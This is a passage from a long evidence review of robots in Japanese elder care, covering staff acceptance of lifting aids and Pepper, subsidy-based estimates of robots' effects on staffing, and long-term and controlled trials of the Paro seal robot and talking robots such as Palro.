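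A home that has paid for a robot has more reason to make it work than Sakura, which had no money at stake. Vogt and König (2021), in *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, visited four homes in early 2019 and interviewed the managers, usually for two hours.

A home in Yokohama bought powered suits to support carers' backs but stopped using them. According to the manager, even a trained worker needed at least half an hour and a colleague's help to put one on, which was too slow for emergencies and for planned lifts. If the colleague helped throughout, this took at least an hour of staff time before the first lift. The half hour is the manager's estimate, not a timed measurement, but it fits the complaints about slow set-up in MHLW's fiscal 2018 survey.

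The same home had put a Pepper on its reception desk to register visitors. Visitors, not staff or residents, objected strongly to the robot, and when Vogt and König came, it was standing round the corner under a grey blanket. The staff liked their wireless headsets, which let them talk with both hands free and needed hardly any training.

A home in Kyoto was still using its robotic bed, though not as the maker intended. The bed splits down the middle and one half turns into a wheelchair, so nobody has to lift the resident. The surface was slippery, and residents could slide during the change unless a carer held them in place, which was itself hard physical work. Staff had begun to spread a blanket over the surface to reduce the sliding, but the blanket could get caught in the mechanism. On a government form, this home would count as a continuing user of the device, and perhaps a satisfied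 one.

The Kyoto director had also bought cleaning robots to free her staff from housework. The staff were very reluctant to use them, which she attributed to the staff's age. Vogt and König noticed that the robots were small enough for residents to trip over and didn't clean very thoroughly. The staff at Sakura had accepted a similar machine, so taking over a chore that carers dislike is evidently not enough to make them accept a robot.

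The fourth home that Vogt and König describe, in Nara, had bought very few devices. It asked one staff member to follow new devices and find out how they had worked in other homes before management discussed buying any. The same person then trained the others. This is an inexpensive way to avoid the inflated expectations that later lead to disappointment, but a home that relies on other homes' bad experiences may miss a device that would have suited it.

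Vogt and König's evidence comes from only four homes, and mainly from managers. They also cite a more favourable 2018 survey of 1,000 care workers by the recruitment service Helpman Japan. Among those whose workplaces had robotic devices and information technology, 52.3% were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 45.6% of those whose workplaces did not. Workers also tended to be satisfied with the lifting aids. But 58% of those surveyed worked in places with "robotic devices", so the term must have covered a lot of ordinary equipment. Homes that buy such equipment may also treat their staff better in other ways. And the lifting-aid ratings exclude workers whose homes had got rid of the aids by 2018.

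Robots that don't touch or talk to residents can also create extra work for staff. In *Assembling Sociality in Caring Spaces*, Kodate, Kohli and colleagues (2024) studied an air-purifying robot in one care home in Dublin and one in Tokyo during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each home had it for eight weeks in 2022, and 14 care professionals used it daily. It could not navigate on its own, so staff pushed it by its handles or steered it by remote control. Each home shared the robot between a day centre and a rehabilitation unit but had a charging point in only one of them, so physiotherapists in Tokyo had to fetch it from the day centre and nurses in Dublin from the rehabilitation unit. It was also harder to move on the rubber floor of the Dublin gym.

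### Homes with robots employed more people

If robots create extra work, homes that buy them should need at least as many staff as before. Economists have found this, though they interpret it more favourably than Wright does. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017, when 26% of them had some kind of robot.

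Homes with robots had 48 care workers on average, compared with 40 in homes without them, but larger homes are more likely to buy robots. To separate the effect of robots from the effect of size, Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies between prefectures. From 2015, prefectures could spend central government money on robot subsidies, which typically covered half of a robot's price, up to 100,000 yen. By 2017 some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home, while others planned none. If these plans were unrelated to how homes staffed themselves, they worked rather like a lottery that gave homes in some prefectures a better chance of having a robot.

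Eggleston and colleagues found that one more planned robot per home raised the share of homes with a robot by 43 percentage points. If one of two otherwise similar prefectures planned half a robot more per home, about 21 more homes in every 100 there would have a robot. If homes in that prefecture also employed 6% more care workers on average, the calculation would attribute the whole difference to those 21 homes, which works out to nearly 30% more care workers in each.

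The real estimates are about that size. The percentages in the table are exact conversions of the published logarithmic coefficients, and the ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome for homes with robots | Ordinary comparison, with controls | Estimate from subsidy differences | 95% range of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | +32% | +14% to +53% |
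| All nurses | +7% | +47% | +15% to +88% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% | −27% to +17% |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | +8% | +189% | +108% to +301% |
| Managers who call staff retention a problem | −2 points | −26 points | −50 to −2 points |

Eggleston and colleagues report 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and about twice as many non-regular care workers (those on part-time or fixed-term contracts). They read the coefficients directly as percentages, which works only for small effects. An exact conversion gives nearly three times as many non-regular care workers.

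Either figure is hard to believe. The average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, so even the bottom of the range means 13 more people. Most of the homes with robots had monitoring sensors, and most owners then used them for only a few residents. Such limited use seems unlikely to have led a home to hire that many workers.

A likelier explanation is that the subsidy plans were not entirely random. Municipalities wrote their plans after asking nursing homes which robots they meant to buy, and the prefectures then combined the plans. Prefectures with many ambitious, growing homes may therefore have planned for more robots and also had more staff. The method magnifies such differences. In the example above, anything else that raised staffing by 1% in the more generous prefecture would add nearly five percentage points to the estimated effect of a robot.

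To address this kind of objection, Eggleston and colleagues show that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and they control for the size of each home, its residents' needs, its management practices and other local subsidies. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences. The finding that early robots did not put many care workers out of work is more reliable than the estimate of how many jobs the robots added.

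The result on retention is also uncertain. About a third of managers said they had trouble keeping staff, so a fall of 26 percentage points would nearly eliminate the problem. But the estimate ranges from almost no effect to an impossibly large one, and the drop in actual staff turnover was not statistically significant. The title of the university's own summary, Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, is worded more confidently than the paper. Eggleston and colleagues had no direct measure of care quality in 2017 and inferred from the higher number of nurses that quality had probably not suffered.

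*Robots and labor in nursing homes* (2025), a companion paper by three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, examines quality of care using repeated surveys of the same nursing homes between 2020 and 2022. According to a summary by Eggleston and colleagues, residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. Robots also carried out a growing share of certain care tasks. The analysis allowed for differences in size, management, location and exposure to Covid-19, but the findings are still correlations. Homes that take better care of their residents may also be more willing to buy new equipment.

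### Wright and the economists mostly studied different machines

Of the homes in the 2017 survey, 14.9% had monitoring sensors, 3.3% had floor-standing lifting machines like Hug, and 2.8% had communication robots like Paro and Pepper. At most a quarter of the homes with robots had either of the kinds that Wright watched at Sakura, while more than half had sensors, so the average effect of robots in 2017 is largely the effect of sensors. A bed sensor stays in place, and nobody has to introduce it to the residents every morning.

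The subsidy probably tilted the results further in that direction. At the median prices MHLW found in 2025, the 100,000 yen ceiling is enough to pay half the price of a sensor but only about a fifth of the price of a lifting aid. When Eggleston and colleagues analyzed each type of device separately, the results for sensors were closest to the overall result, but lifting aids also seemed to contribute to the rise in non-regular staff. Since the same subsidy plans encouraged homes to buy both, this method can't cleanly separate their effects.

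The two sides also measured different things. Wright observed how carers spent their time, while Eggleston and colleagues counted employees without knowing their hours. Headcount can rise because a home replaces one full-time worker with two part-timers, which adds no labour, or because it needs extra staff to fetch and supervise its robots. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that robots made part-time work easier to organise. They may be right, but a rise in headcount fits Wright's account just as well.

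Wright argued that robots could make it easier to employ migrant carers who speak little Japanese, because the robots replace conversation with manual tasks. In the same data, homes with robots were indeed about six percentage points more likely to employ foreign workers. The link disappeared when Eggleston and colleagues used the subsidy differences to estimate the robots' effect, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

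A device's type doesn't fully explain how homes respond to lifting machines. Eggleston and colleagues mention a government pilot in 40 nursing homes, where carers said that free-standing lifting machines took time to use but improved communication and safety. Carers at Sakura had complained that Hug interfered with both. MHLW's later survey found that most owners of lifting aids felt the aids had reduced the strain on staff. Hug's failure at Sakura shows how a home can come to reject a lifting machine, but other homes have evidently found ways to use one.

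Communication robots may also do better with a narrower job than leading classes or keeping people company. Eggleston and colleagues cite a 2020 pilot study by Obayashi and Masuyama, who connected communication robots to monitoring sensors and found that this eased the burden on night staff.

Results also depend on whom researchers ask. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing-home managers, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey, only 42% of workers who had used such robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden. About 86% of the managers also agreed that powered suits reduce physical strain, but fewer than 5% of homes owned a suit in 2017, so most of these managers were probably reporting expectations rather than experience.

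### Hardly anyone has measured staff trust twice

None of these studies followed the same care workers' trust in a robot over several years. Wright observed one group of staff for months, but the robots were there for only part of that time. Vogt and König visited each home once. The national survey that Eggleston and colleagues used draws a different sample every year, so it can't track individual homes over time. They tried to repeat their analysis for 2018 but could not, because so many prefectures offered subsidies by then that the differences between prefectures were too small.

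Kodate and colleagues came closest to tracking how trust changes. They interviewed staff before, during and after the trial about their expectations and actual use of the robot. But they had only 14 participants in two countries, and each home had the robot for eight weeks. That is long enough for staff to find practical problems, such as a charger in the wrong room, but too short to show whether they trust the robot more or less after a year of using it.

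## Does Paro still help after a year?

Sakura tried Paro for six weeks. Paro's developers followed it in another Japanese facility for five years and reported that residents' moods still improved when they spent time with it, but their study had no comparison group. The main controlled trials abroad gave people Paro for 12 weeks at most.

### A robot meant to be hard to tire of

Takanori Shibata, an engineer at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), began work on Paro in 1993. He chose a baby seal because people know dogs and cats well enough to notice how a robot differs from them, but few have ever held a seal. The 2004 version was 57 centimetres long and weighed 2.7 kilograms. According to AIST's *Seal-Type Robot "PARO" to Be Marketed with Best Healing Effect* (2004), it had touch sensors over its whole body and in its whiskers, as well as sensors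 for light, temperature and posture. A microphone system let it recognise speech and locate sounds. It could move its eyelids, upper body and flippers.

Wada, Shibata and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses*, explain how Paro turns these signals into behaviour. The software keeps a number for each of several internal states, which the developers describe in emotional terms. Touch and sound change the numbers, and the changes fade with time. The numbers and a daily rhythm of sleep and waking determine which basic movement or pose comes next. The numbers also set how fast Paro moves and how often it repeats the movement, so a small set of movements produces behaviour that is hard to predict. A sudden loud noise triggers a separate reaction in which Paro turns towards it.

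Paro also learns from people. Its software treats stroking as a reward and hitting as a punishment, so if a woman strokes Paro each time it lifts its head, it will gradually lift its head more often. It also starts to respond to a name that people use repeatedly. Shibata (2007), in *Mentally Soothing Robot "Paro"*, wrote that he wanted a robot that was "difficult to tire of" and that would build a relationship with people by learning in this way.

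This design suits a person living alone with Paro better than it suits a nursing home. When a dozen residents stroke the same robot and call it by different names, it can't adapt to any one of them. A resident with severe memory loss may not notice even if it did. If Paro stays interesting in a nursing home, its fur, its unpredictable movements and the people around it probably matter more than its learning.

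### Twice a week at Toyoura

Shibata wanted to know whether people get used to a robot and then tire of it. He and his colleagues first spent five weeks at a day centre, where 23 women aged 73 to 93 met Paro one to three days a week, usually for about 20 minutes. Before and after each session, Wada and colleagues asked the women to choose one of 20 drawn faces, numbered from 1 (happiest) to 20 (saddest). Twelve women gave enough answers to analyse. Their average score after the sessions was about 3.0 every week, but their average before the sessions ranged from about 3.0 to 5.3. In the week when they arrived happiest, Paro hardly improved their mood because it was already good, which could be mistaken for boredom by anyone who looked only at the size of the improvement.

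The longer study began in August 2003 at Toyoura, a health facility in Tsukuba with about 100 residents and three Paros provided for the study. Shibata (2004) describes it in *人とロボットの共生と学習に関する研究*, a report to the agency that funded him. Fourteen women aged 77 to 98 took part. They had sessions with Paro on Wednesdays and Saturdays from two to three in the afternoon. One or two carers ran each session, which took two to four hours of staff time a week in total. Other residents could join if they wished.

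The researchers used a scale of seven faces to measure mood before and after the sessions. They also used the Geriatric Depression Scale, a set of 15 yes-or-no questions on which a score of six or more indicates depression.

| Time | What happened at Toyoura |
|---|---|
| August 2003 | 14 women begin the sessions |
| End of October 2003 | One has left; she liked Paro but did not get on with the other participants |
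| November 2003 and January 2004 | Attendance dips because of other events and then an outbreak of colds |
| End of June 2004 | 11 women remain, after one death and one move out of the facility |
| After one year | Researchers report better mood after sessions and lower depression scores |
| After three years | Researchers report that mood still improves |
| After five years | Researchers report that mood still improves and that residents still have a relationship with the robots |

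In *Robot Therapy at a Health Service Facility for the Aged*, Wada, Shibata and Tanie (2006) concluded that residents' feelings had improved continuously over a year with Paro. However, they chart the moods of only two women and the depression scores of one. Her scores were in the depressed range before Paro arrived, fell after she began the sessions and stayed lower. AIST went further in its announcement, stating that contact with Paro had eliminated depression. One woman's recovery is weak support for that, since she could have improved for many other reasons.

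About 15 people came to a typical session, including residents who were not in the study. The average number of study participants fell over the year, but Shibata concluded that they had not tired of Paro. Three women had dropped out and illness kept others away, so attendance would have fallen whether or not the participants were bored. The residents who weren't in the study are better evidence of lasting interest because they joined by choice, though some may have come for the company and others may have been new to the facility.

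The later results come from *A Progress Report of 3 Years Robot Therapy* (Wada, Shibata and Tanie, 2007) and *Long-term robot therapy in a health service facility for the aged* (Wada, Shibata and Kawaguchi, 2009). They can't show that the same people stayed interested for five years. Two of the 14 women had died or moved out within about ten months, and at that rate only about 40% of the group would have remained after five years. A health facility also aims to send its residents home, so by 2008 many of the people stroking Paro must have met it fairly recently.

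A nursing home can therefore keep benefiting from novelty long after each resident's interest has faded, as long as new residents keep arriving. The robot stops being new mainly for the staff. Toyoura's staff kept the sessions going, which suggests that they thought Paro was worth the effort. But the researchers also visited once or twice a month, and staff might have put Paro away sooner without these visits. AIST's *Paro Found to Improve Brain Function in Patients with Cognition Disorders* (2006) also reports that Paro was still in use and still popular at facilities that had introduced it in August 2003, but gives no figures for how often they used it.

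### All day in a care house

*Social Effects of Robot Therapy in a Care House* (Wada and Shibata, 2009) describes a year in which residents of a care house had access to two Paros for more than nine hours a day. A care house is a home for older people who can mostly look after themselves. Eleven women and one man, aged 67 to 89, took part, according to *Method to Record and Analyze the Operation of Seal Robot* (Kuramochi, Wada and colleagues, 2021). The researchers explained how the robots worked and put them on tables in the public areas, where residents could play with them or ignore them. Nobody had to lead a session, but the 2004 model ran for only an hour and a half on a full battery, so somebody presumably had to keep charging the robots.

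Wada and Shibata used a "free pile sort" to find out how close the residents were to each other. In this interview, a person sorts a set of names into piles according to who belongs together. If many residents put the same two names in one pile, the two probably have a close tie. Twelve residents make 66 possible pairs, and the researchers can compare how many are close at different times. After the robots had gone, Wada and Shibata concluded that Paro had encouraged the residents to talk to each other and had strengthened their ties over the year.

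Paro could plausibly have brought residents closer, because a robot on a table gives people a place to gather and something to talk about. But neighbours may also grow closer over a year without a robot, and the study had no second care house for comparison. The pile sort also can't show whether residents still found Paro interesting at the end. They may have first come to the table for Paro and later come to see each other, in which case the benefit would have lasted after their interest in the robot faded.

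### What else could explain the results

At Toyoura, each session gave the women an hour of company and a carer's attention as well as a robot, so a singalong might have raised their mood scores just as much. Paro's researchers knew how to test for this, as *Robot Assisted Activity at a Health Service Facility for the Aged*, a paper from 2002, has a section on a "placebo seal robot". Shibata's account of the one-year study mentions no comparison with a placebo.

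The people who evaluated Paro had also developed it. AIST licensed the robot to Intelligent System, a new company it supported. The company planned to start leasing Paros to homes for older people on 20 September 2004, the month the Toyoura experiments ended, according to AIST. This doesn't make the results false, but with only 14 participants, much depends on which women's charts the researchers choose to show. Residents may also have pointed to a happier face to please their visitors. Women who were ill or in hospital missed sessions, so the mood scores come only from days when they were well enough to attend.

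The brain-wave study that AIST announced in 2006 needed a control group even more. The researchers recorded the brain waves of 14 people with dementia or similar conditions before and after about 20 minutes with Paro, and reported that brain function had improved in seven. If the readings drift up or down at random and any rise counts as an improvement, about half the group would appear to improve by chance.

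In the long studies, Paro's developers report that residents' moods were still improved after many months. If the improvement had come only from the robot's novelty, it should have disappeared within weeks. However, the developers could not separate Paro's effect from the effect of everything else in the session.

### Controlled trials outside Japan

New Zealand researchers ran two randomised trials. In the first, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care home either to an hour with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks or to the home's normal activities. Their paper, *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, reports that loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the control group. The researchers also measured depression and quality of life, but the abstract reports no such difference for either.

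They also observed that residents talked to Paro and touched it more than they did the home's dog. Paro was new and the dog already lived there, so residents may have been responding to Paro's novelty rather than finding it better company. After a year in the home, Paro might have received no more attention than the dog.

In *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia*, Liang, Piroth and colleagues (2017) recruited 30 people with dementia who lived at home and attended day centres, along with their family carers. Half had 30-minute group sessions with Paro two or three times a week for six weeks, and also had a Paro at home. At the day centres, observers saw people in the Paro group smiling or looking happy 82% of the time, compared with 57% in the control group, and talking to staff 47% of the time, compared with 26%. Agitation and stress hormones did not differ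 significantly between the groups.

Part of this difference may be due to the setting. A researcher led the Paro sessions in a separate room with three to six people, while the control group took part in the centres' usual bingo, quizzes and exercises. People may well talk more to staff in a small group where somebody hands them things, whether or not Paro is one of them.

Liang and colleagues also measured depressive symptoms at the start, after six weeks with Paro, and six weeks after taking Paro away. Higher scores mean worse symptoms.

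| Group | Start | After six weeks | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paro | 6.4 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Control | 8.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Depressive symptoms in the Paro group rose after the robot was taken away, and Liang and colleagues suggest that its removal undid its benefit. But the control group had improved more during the first six weeks, without Paro, so the scores don't show that Paro relieved depression. Taking Paro away may have upset people, which would matter to any home that borrows one for a trial, but the groups, with 13 people in one and 11 in the other, were too small to be sure.

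Two people refused Paro both at the day centre and at home, and another kept switching it off. The seven who responded consistently well averaged 43 out of 100 on a test of mental ability, and the others averaged 13. Many family carers felt they had to stay and supervise, as the staff at Sakura did.

Trials in other countries have had mixed results. In Liang and colleagues' summary, one trial of twice-weekly sessions over 12 weeks found less agitation and depression. In another, Paro had no clear advantage over a humanoid robot or a live dog, and people who had Paro seemed to become more irritable. In a small Australian trial, people who had Paro had a better quality of life than those in a reading group, but they wandered more.

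### How much does the robot add to the toy?

The best way to test what the robot itself contributes is to compare it with the same seal switched off. Wendy Moyle and colleagues did this in Australia in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. They assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same sessions with Paro's robotic functions off, and the third had their usual care.

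In video recordings, residents with a working Paro looked at it more and talked more than residents with a switched-off one. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents with usual care. But the working robot was not significantly better than the switched-off one for mood or agitation, and scores on a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between any of the groups. The electronics seem to keep residents' attention, but much of the comfort may come from having something soft to hold.

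A Japanese experiment with three other robots also suggests that touch is important. In *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*, Otaka, Osawa and colleagues (2024) showed a small humanoid, a talking doll and a robot cat to 29 nursing-home residents. Each resident first looked at the robot, then heard it, and then held it, for about 30 seconds each. Software rated how happy the residents' faces looked on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.10 when they looked at the robot and when they heard it, and 0.21 when they could touch it. The increase was significant for the doll and the cat but not for the humanoid. Because touch always came last, some of the increase may reflect residents getting used to the situation.

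Otaka and colleagues also question whether novelty affects people with dementia in the usual way. They cite an earlier study in which people with cognitive decline found their first encounter with a robot somewhat stressful. For such residents, familiarity could make Paro more welcome. Others may not remember last week's session, so Paro could seem new to them each time. In either case, steady smiles over a year wouldn't show that Paro kept its appeal after the novelty wore off, as it would have to with staff.

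Reviews disagree on whether such robots relieve the symptoms of dementia. Otaka and colleagues describe one meta-analysis and one scoping review that found significant effects of Paro on agitation and depression. A second meta-analysis found little evidence of benefit for cognition or for psychiatric and behavioural symptoms, but it covered several types of robot, which may partly explain the difference. If the trials behind these reviews lasted about as long as those in New Zealand and Australia, these reviews provide little evidence about what happens after a year.

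### A manual for the person next to Paro

In Japan, staff often decide for themselves how to use Paro, and the results vary with their skill. Kanagawa Prefecture, where Sakura is, met this problem early, in a 2010 programme that lent four kinds of robot to seven facilities for three months. Two of the facilities received Paro. かながわ福祉サービス振興会's *2010年度 介護・医療分野ロボット普及推進事業 最終報告書* (2011) concludes that bringing in a robot is not enough, and that staff need to know how to use it and with whom.

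Researchers therefore wrote a manual based on what skilled carers did with Paro. *Field test of manual for robot therapy using seal robot*, a 2012 paper, describes a test in four facilities with nine carers and 12 older people. After reading the manual, the carers handled the sessions better and the older people smiled more. The abstract mentions no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from carers trying harder because researchers were watching.

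Kuramochi and colleagues later turned the advice in a Paro guidebook into a 13-point checklist for the carer, or "handler". The handler should put Paro where everyone can see and reach it, encourage people to interact with it, and get down to the resident's eye level. The handler should let a reluctant resident join in at their own pace and, at the end, ask for Paro back instead of taking it away. An observer rates each point on four levels, from "not met" to "expected".

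Kuramochi and colleagues tried the checklist in a nursing home, a group home and two day centres in Tokyo, with 12 handlers and 21 older people. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, partly to prevent boredom. From 40 observed cases they built a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates how likely one event is given another. In cases where a resident hugged Paro, the model gave a 48% probability that the handler had put it where everyone could see it easily, and a 36% probability that everyone could reach it easily. They infer that visibility matters more than reach for getting people to hug Paro.

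Those two numbers alone don't support the advice to put Paro in easy view. If handlers put it there in 48% of all cases, then easy view was no more common when residents hugged Paro, and the placement made no visible difference. Judging the advice requires comparing cases with and without a hug, and 40 cases are very few for a model with 13 handler actions, 15 resident reactions and a range of dementia symptoms. The handlers did find the model useful for planning sessions, and the checklist would help a new carer even if the probabilities are wrong.

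None of these studies tested whether homes with a manual keep using Paro for longer than homes that leave it on a table. At Toyoura, sessions at fixed times continued for years, with regular visits from researchers. In the care house, residents used Paro freely for a year without a handler, but they were relatively independent. At Sakura, where residents were frailer, staff had no time to supervise free access. This suggests that frailer residents need planned sessions more, although the three places differed in many other ways. With a timetable, staff also know in advance how much work Paro will be. A manager can plan for two hours a week, but staff are likely to put away a robot that might need watching at any moment.

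In *Use of Robotic Pet in a Distributed Layout Elderly Housing with Services*, Hori, Kato and colleagues lent Paro on and off for seven months to a housing scheme for older people and followed three residents with cognitive problems. The residents' scores for disturbed behaviour fell while Paro was there and rose when it was away. This pattern is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison, because a resident's general decline or recovery would not follow the loan dates. But Shibata, Paro's inventor, was one of the researchers, and everyone could see whether Paro was in the building. Paro may also have seemed new each time it returned, so the study can't show how the three residents would have responded if it had stayed.

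## What became of Pepper and other talking robots?

SoftBank stopped making Pepper in August 2020 because unsold robots were piling up. By then some nursing homes had given up on theirs, while others still used Pepper or a smaller rival, Palro, to lead exercise classes. A talking robot's task is harder than Paro's because residents have to hear and follow it, it has to recognise what they say, and it needs new material every week. Where these robots did well, a member of staff usually did part of the robot's work.

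### Half an hour with Palro

Palro is a humanoid robot small enough to carry, from the Japanese company Fujisoft. It sings, dances, tells stories and runs quizzes and exercises. The version for businesses costs about 670,000 yen. *Preliminary study on the benefits of using the robot PALRO* (Inoue, Yatsu and colleagues, 2022) describes group sessions for people with dementia at five facilities in Kanagawa Prefecture.

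Before each session, staff checked that residents were well enough to take part, brought up to ten of them to a common room and seated them in a semicircle around the robot, Palro. An occupational therapist introduced Palro, which then followed a fixed programme.

| Part of the session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Palro introduces itself | 2 |
| Small talk | 3 |
| Light exercise | 5 |
| Quiz and game | 5 |
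| Seated exercise to music | 5 |
| Short stories | 2 |
| Photograph | 5 |
| Closing remarks | 2 |

The therapist encouraged residents to talk to Palro, stepped in when it failed to recognise quiet speech or a strong accent, and closed the session. Palro can't recognise speech while it is talking, so a resident who answers too early gets no response.

Two trained observers rated the residents' well-being every five minutes on a scale from −5 to +5, where +1 is neutral. The group's average was higher during the session than in the half hour before or after. Of the 77 residents, 65 (84.4%) averaged above neutral while Palro performed. The abstract describes these 65 as having improved, but the figure would also include residents who were already cheerful before the session. There was no control group, so the therapist might have done as well using a quiz book instead of Palro. Inoue and colleagues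 also excluded residents with impaired sight or hearing, who would probably have benefited less from a talking robot.

### Pepper still needed a carer

*Impact of the introduction of a verbal socially assistive robot* (Nakamura, Nihei and colleagues, 2020) describes how one nursing home prepared for Pepper and then used it for two weeks. At a workshop, three carers chose to use the robot for group exercise, conversation and games. Introducing it took three weeks. For safety it stayed in one spot in the living room, and a carer operated it during exercise classes.

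One carer ran those classes both before and after Pepper came, but with Pepper there the carer no longer had to demonstrate at the front and instead went round helping and encouraging individual residents. Before Pepper, carers spent 3.6% of their time in the living room talking with residents, or about two minutes an hour. That rose to 6.8% on the robot's first day and was 6.3% on day 14, or about four minutes an hour. The paper concludes that relationships improved, but the study had only eight carers and the difference was not statistically significant.

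Pepper also did more of the demonstrating on day 14 than on day 1, because the carers came to rely on it more over the two weeks as they learned how much they could leave to it. At Sakura, by contrast, the carer had copied the robot while it performed. Using a robot did not reduce the number of workers needed at either home.

In 2019 Kolstad, Yamaguchi and colleagues visited two nursing homes in Hyogo and a day-care centre in Kyoto for *Integrating Socially Assistive Robots into Japanese Nursing Care*. They interviewed managers and nursing staff about Paro, Pepper and Qoobo (a cushion with a tail that moves when stroked), and watched residents use the robots. Pepper greeted visitors and led the daily stretching from the middle of the room while a staff member encouraged people from the side. Residents could use Pepper or Paro alone, but usually had a carer with them.

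The staff valued the robots for different reasons. One carer spent her days talking to people who no longer answered, and was glad when they responded to Paro with even a small sound or a "kawaii" ("cute"). Staff mostly gave Qoobo to one resident who disliked dealing with other people. The problems were familiar from Sakura. Some carers had no time to use Paro and others didn't like it, and staff had to keep it away from the table at mealtimes because residents had occasionally tried to feed it. Residents with better mental abilities could find it less interesting.

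All three facilities were positive about their robots, but Kolstad and colleagues had picked the facilities from a public list of those that use Paro, which would tend to leave out any that had stopped using it. Staff also credited Paro with slowing dementia, which interviews can't establish. One interviewee said the benefit was hard to prove because a nursing robot ought to halve the number of staff or let them provide more care, but its effect is mostly on residents' state of mind, which is harder to see.

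### The government tested 19 robots

AMED, the medical research agency, funded a much larger trial in fiscal 2016 under the care-robot programme that grew out of MHLW and METI's policy. The trial involved 96 facilities and 19 models already on the market. Most facilities observed their residents for four weeks without a robot, used one robot for eight weeks, took a four-week break and then used a second. Two models had no close equivalent, so the facilities that tried them kept the same robot throughout. Nurses, doctors and qualified care workers at each facility recorded how independently residents managed 59 everyday activities and how active they were in general.

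Of the 930 people who began, 866 completed the first eight weeks with a robot, and 296 of those (34.2%) improved in some way. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Robots help improve independence of elderly* reported this as a 34% increase in independent living, but the figure is the share of participants who improved and doesn't show how much they improved. The newspaper also reported that the government would consider making communication robots a priority field because of this result.

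The trial was weak evidence for such a decision. It had no group without a robot. The researchers excluded people who got better during the first four weeks, but this couldn't rule out later improvements that would have happened anyway. The staff who scored the residents also knew about the robot. If a resident counts as improved after a gain on any one of the 59 activities scored, and staff wrongly record a gain on each activity 0.7% of the time, about a third of residents will seem to improve by chance (assuming the errors are independent).

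The trial also excluded people with dementia, because participants had to be able to understand the robot. Many residents at Sakura could not have taken part.

Comparisons between facilities are more useful. One robot detected when a resident had been lying or sitting on the bed for a long time, typically half an hour, and suggested going somewhere else, such as the dining room. Six organisations tried this robot with at least 20 people each. The share who improved ranged from 81.5% in the most successful organisation to 4.5% in the least successful, with the others at 57.7%, 50.0%, 31.6% and 13.9%.

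According to the trial's report, the two least successful organisations had installed the robot without planning how to use it. At the most successful one, the robot's suggestion also appeared on a carer's phone or the staff-room computer. The carer then checked whether the resident had gone, and watched those who were starting to walk again. Staff also put books, newspapers and tea things in the day room to give residents a reason to stay there. Some residents might have improved just as much if a carer had made the suggestion, but few carers have time to do that every half hour.

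One facility tried three kinds of robot in separate units and went through its care records for signs that the work had become easier.

| What the robot did | Residents who improved | Carers whose burden fell |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted residents to get up and go out of the room | 22 of 27 (81%) | 4 of 43 (9%) |
| Responded to touch, speech or its surroundings | 7 of 19 (37%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Led exercises, quizzes and other activities | 16 of 43 (37%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |

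Residents improved most in the unit where carers got the least relief. Carers there said planning took time and they were providing more care than before, though many found it rewarding to see residents get better. In the other two units, carers said they no longer had to lead exercises or could leave residents with the robot for a while. The best choice of robot would therefore have depended on whether a manager wanted to save labour or help residents walk again.

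The prompting robot also has the longest follow-up, at 168 days. Among the 76 residents who stayed to the end, the share who had improved was 43.4% on day 24 and 53.9% at each of the three later checks, so the benefit lasted five and a half months but stopped growing after the first two months. Among all 163 participants on day 24, the share was 31.9%, so part of the overall rise to 53.9% came from people leaving the study. At one of the four organisations that continued, almost nobody had improved at any point.

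### What went wrong

Ittokai, a nursing-home operator in the Tokyo area, introduced three Peppers in 2016 to lead singing and exercises. An executive told The Wall Street Journal (*Humanoid Robot Keeps Getting Fired From His Jobs*, 2021) that residents were excited at first because the robot was new, "but they lost interest sooner than expected." Pepper had only a limited set of exercises, and mechanical faults sometimes stopped it mid-session. Ittokai gave up its Peppers after three years. At about $900 a month each, they would have cost around $97,000.

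If residents lost interest early, Ittokai kept paying long afterward. A contract may have required it to, since a private customer in the same article had signed up for three years.

The government trial ran into the same problem with repetition. Its report warns that people tire of a robot that always uses the same phrases, and may reject it if its prompts are repetitive or badly timed. It recommends varied wording, and programmes that busy staff can easily choose and adjust. These recommendations conflict, because somebody has to prepare the new material. A carer who leads a class can change the song when people look bored, whereas Pepper's operator has to find another programme or buy one.

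Hearing was another obstacle. Older people tend to lose the high frequencies first, and the report found that many of the robots' voices were poorly suited to this. Residents at Sakura had the same trouble with Pepper. The report recommends adjustable pitch, slower speech and shorter phrases. Even with these changes, a robot like Palro needs someone nearby to repeat what a quiet resident has said.

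Breakdowns matter more when the robot is performing in front of a group. A company that wanted Pepper to chant scriptures at funerals sent it back after it kept failing in rehearsal, because the manager feared it might stop during a ceremony. A nursing home can recover from a breakdown more easily, but only if a carer is free to take over the class, so frequent failures make the robot less useful to a home that is short of staff.

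### Did residents want a robot that talks?

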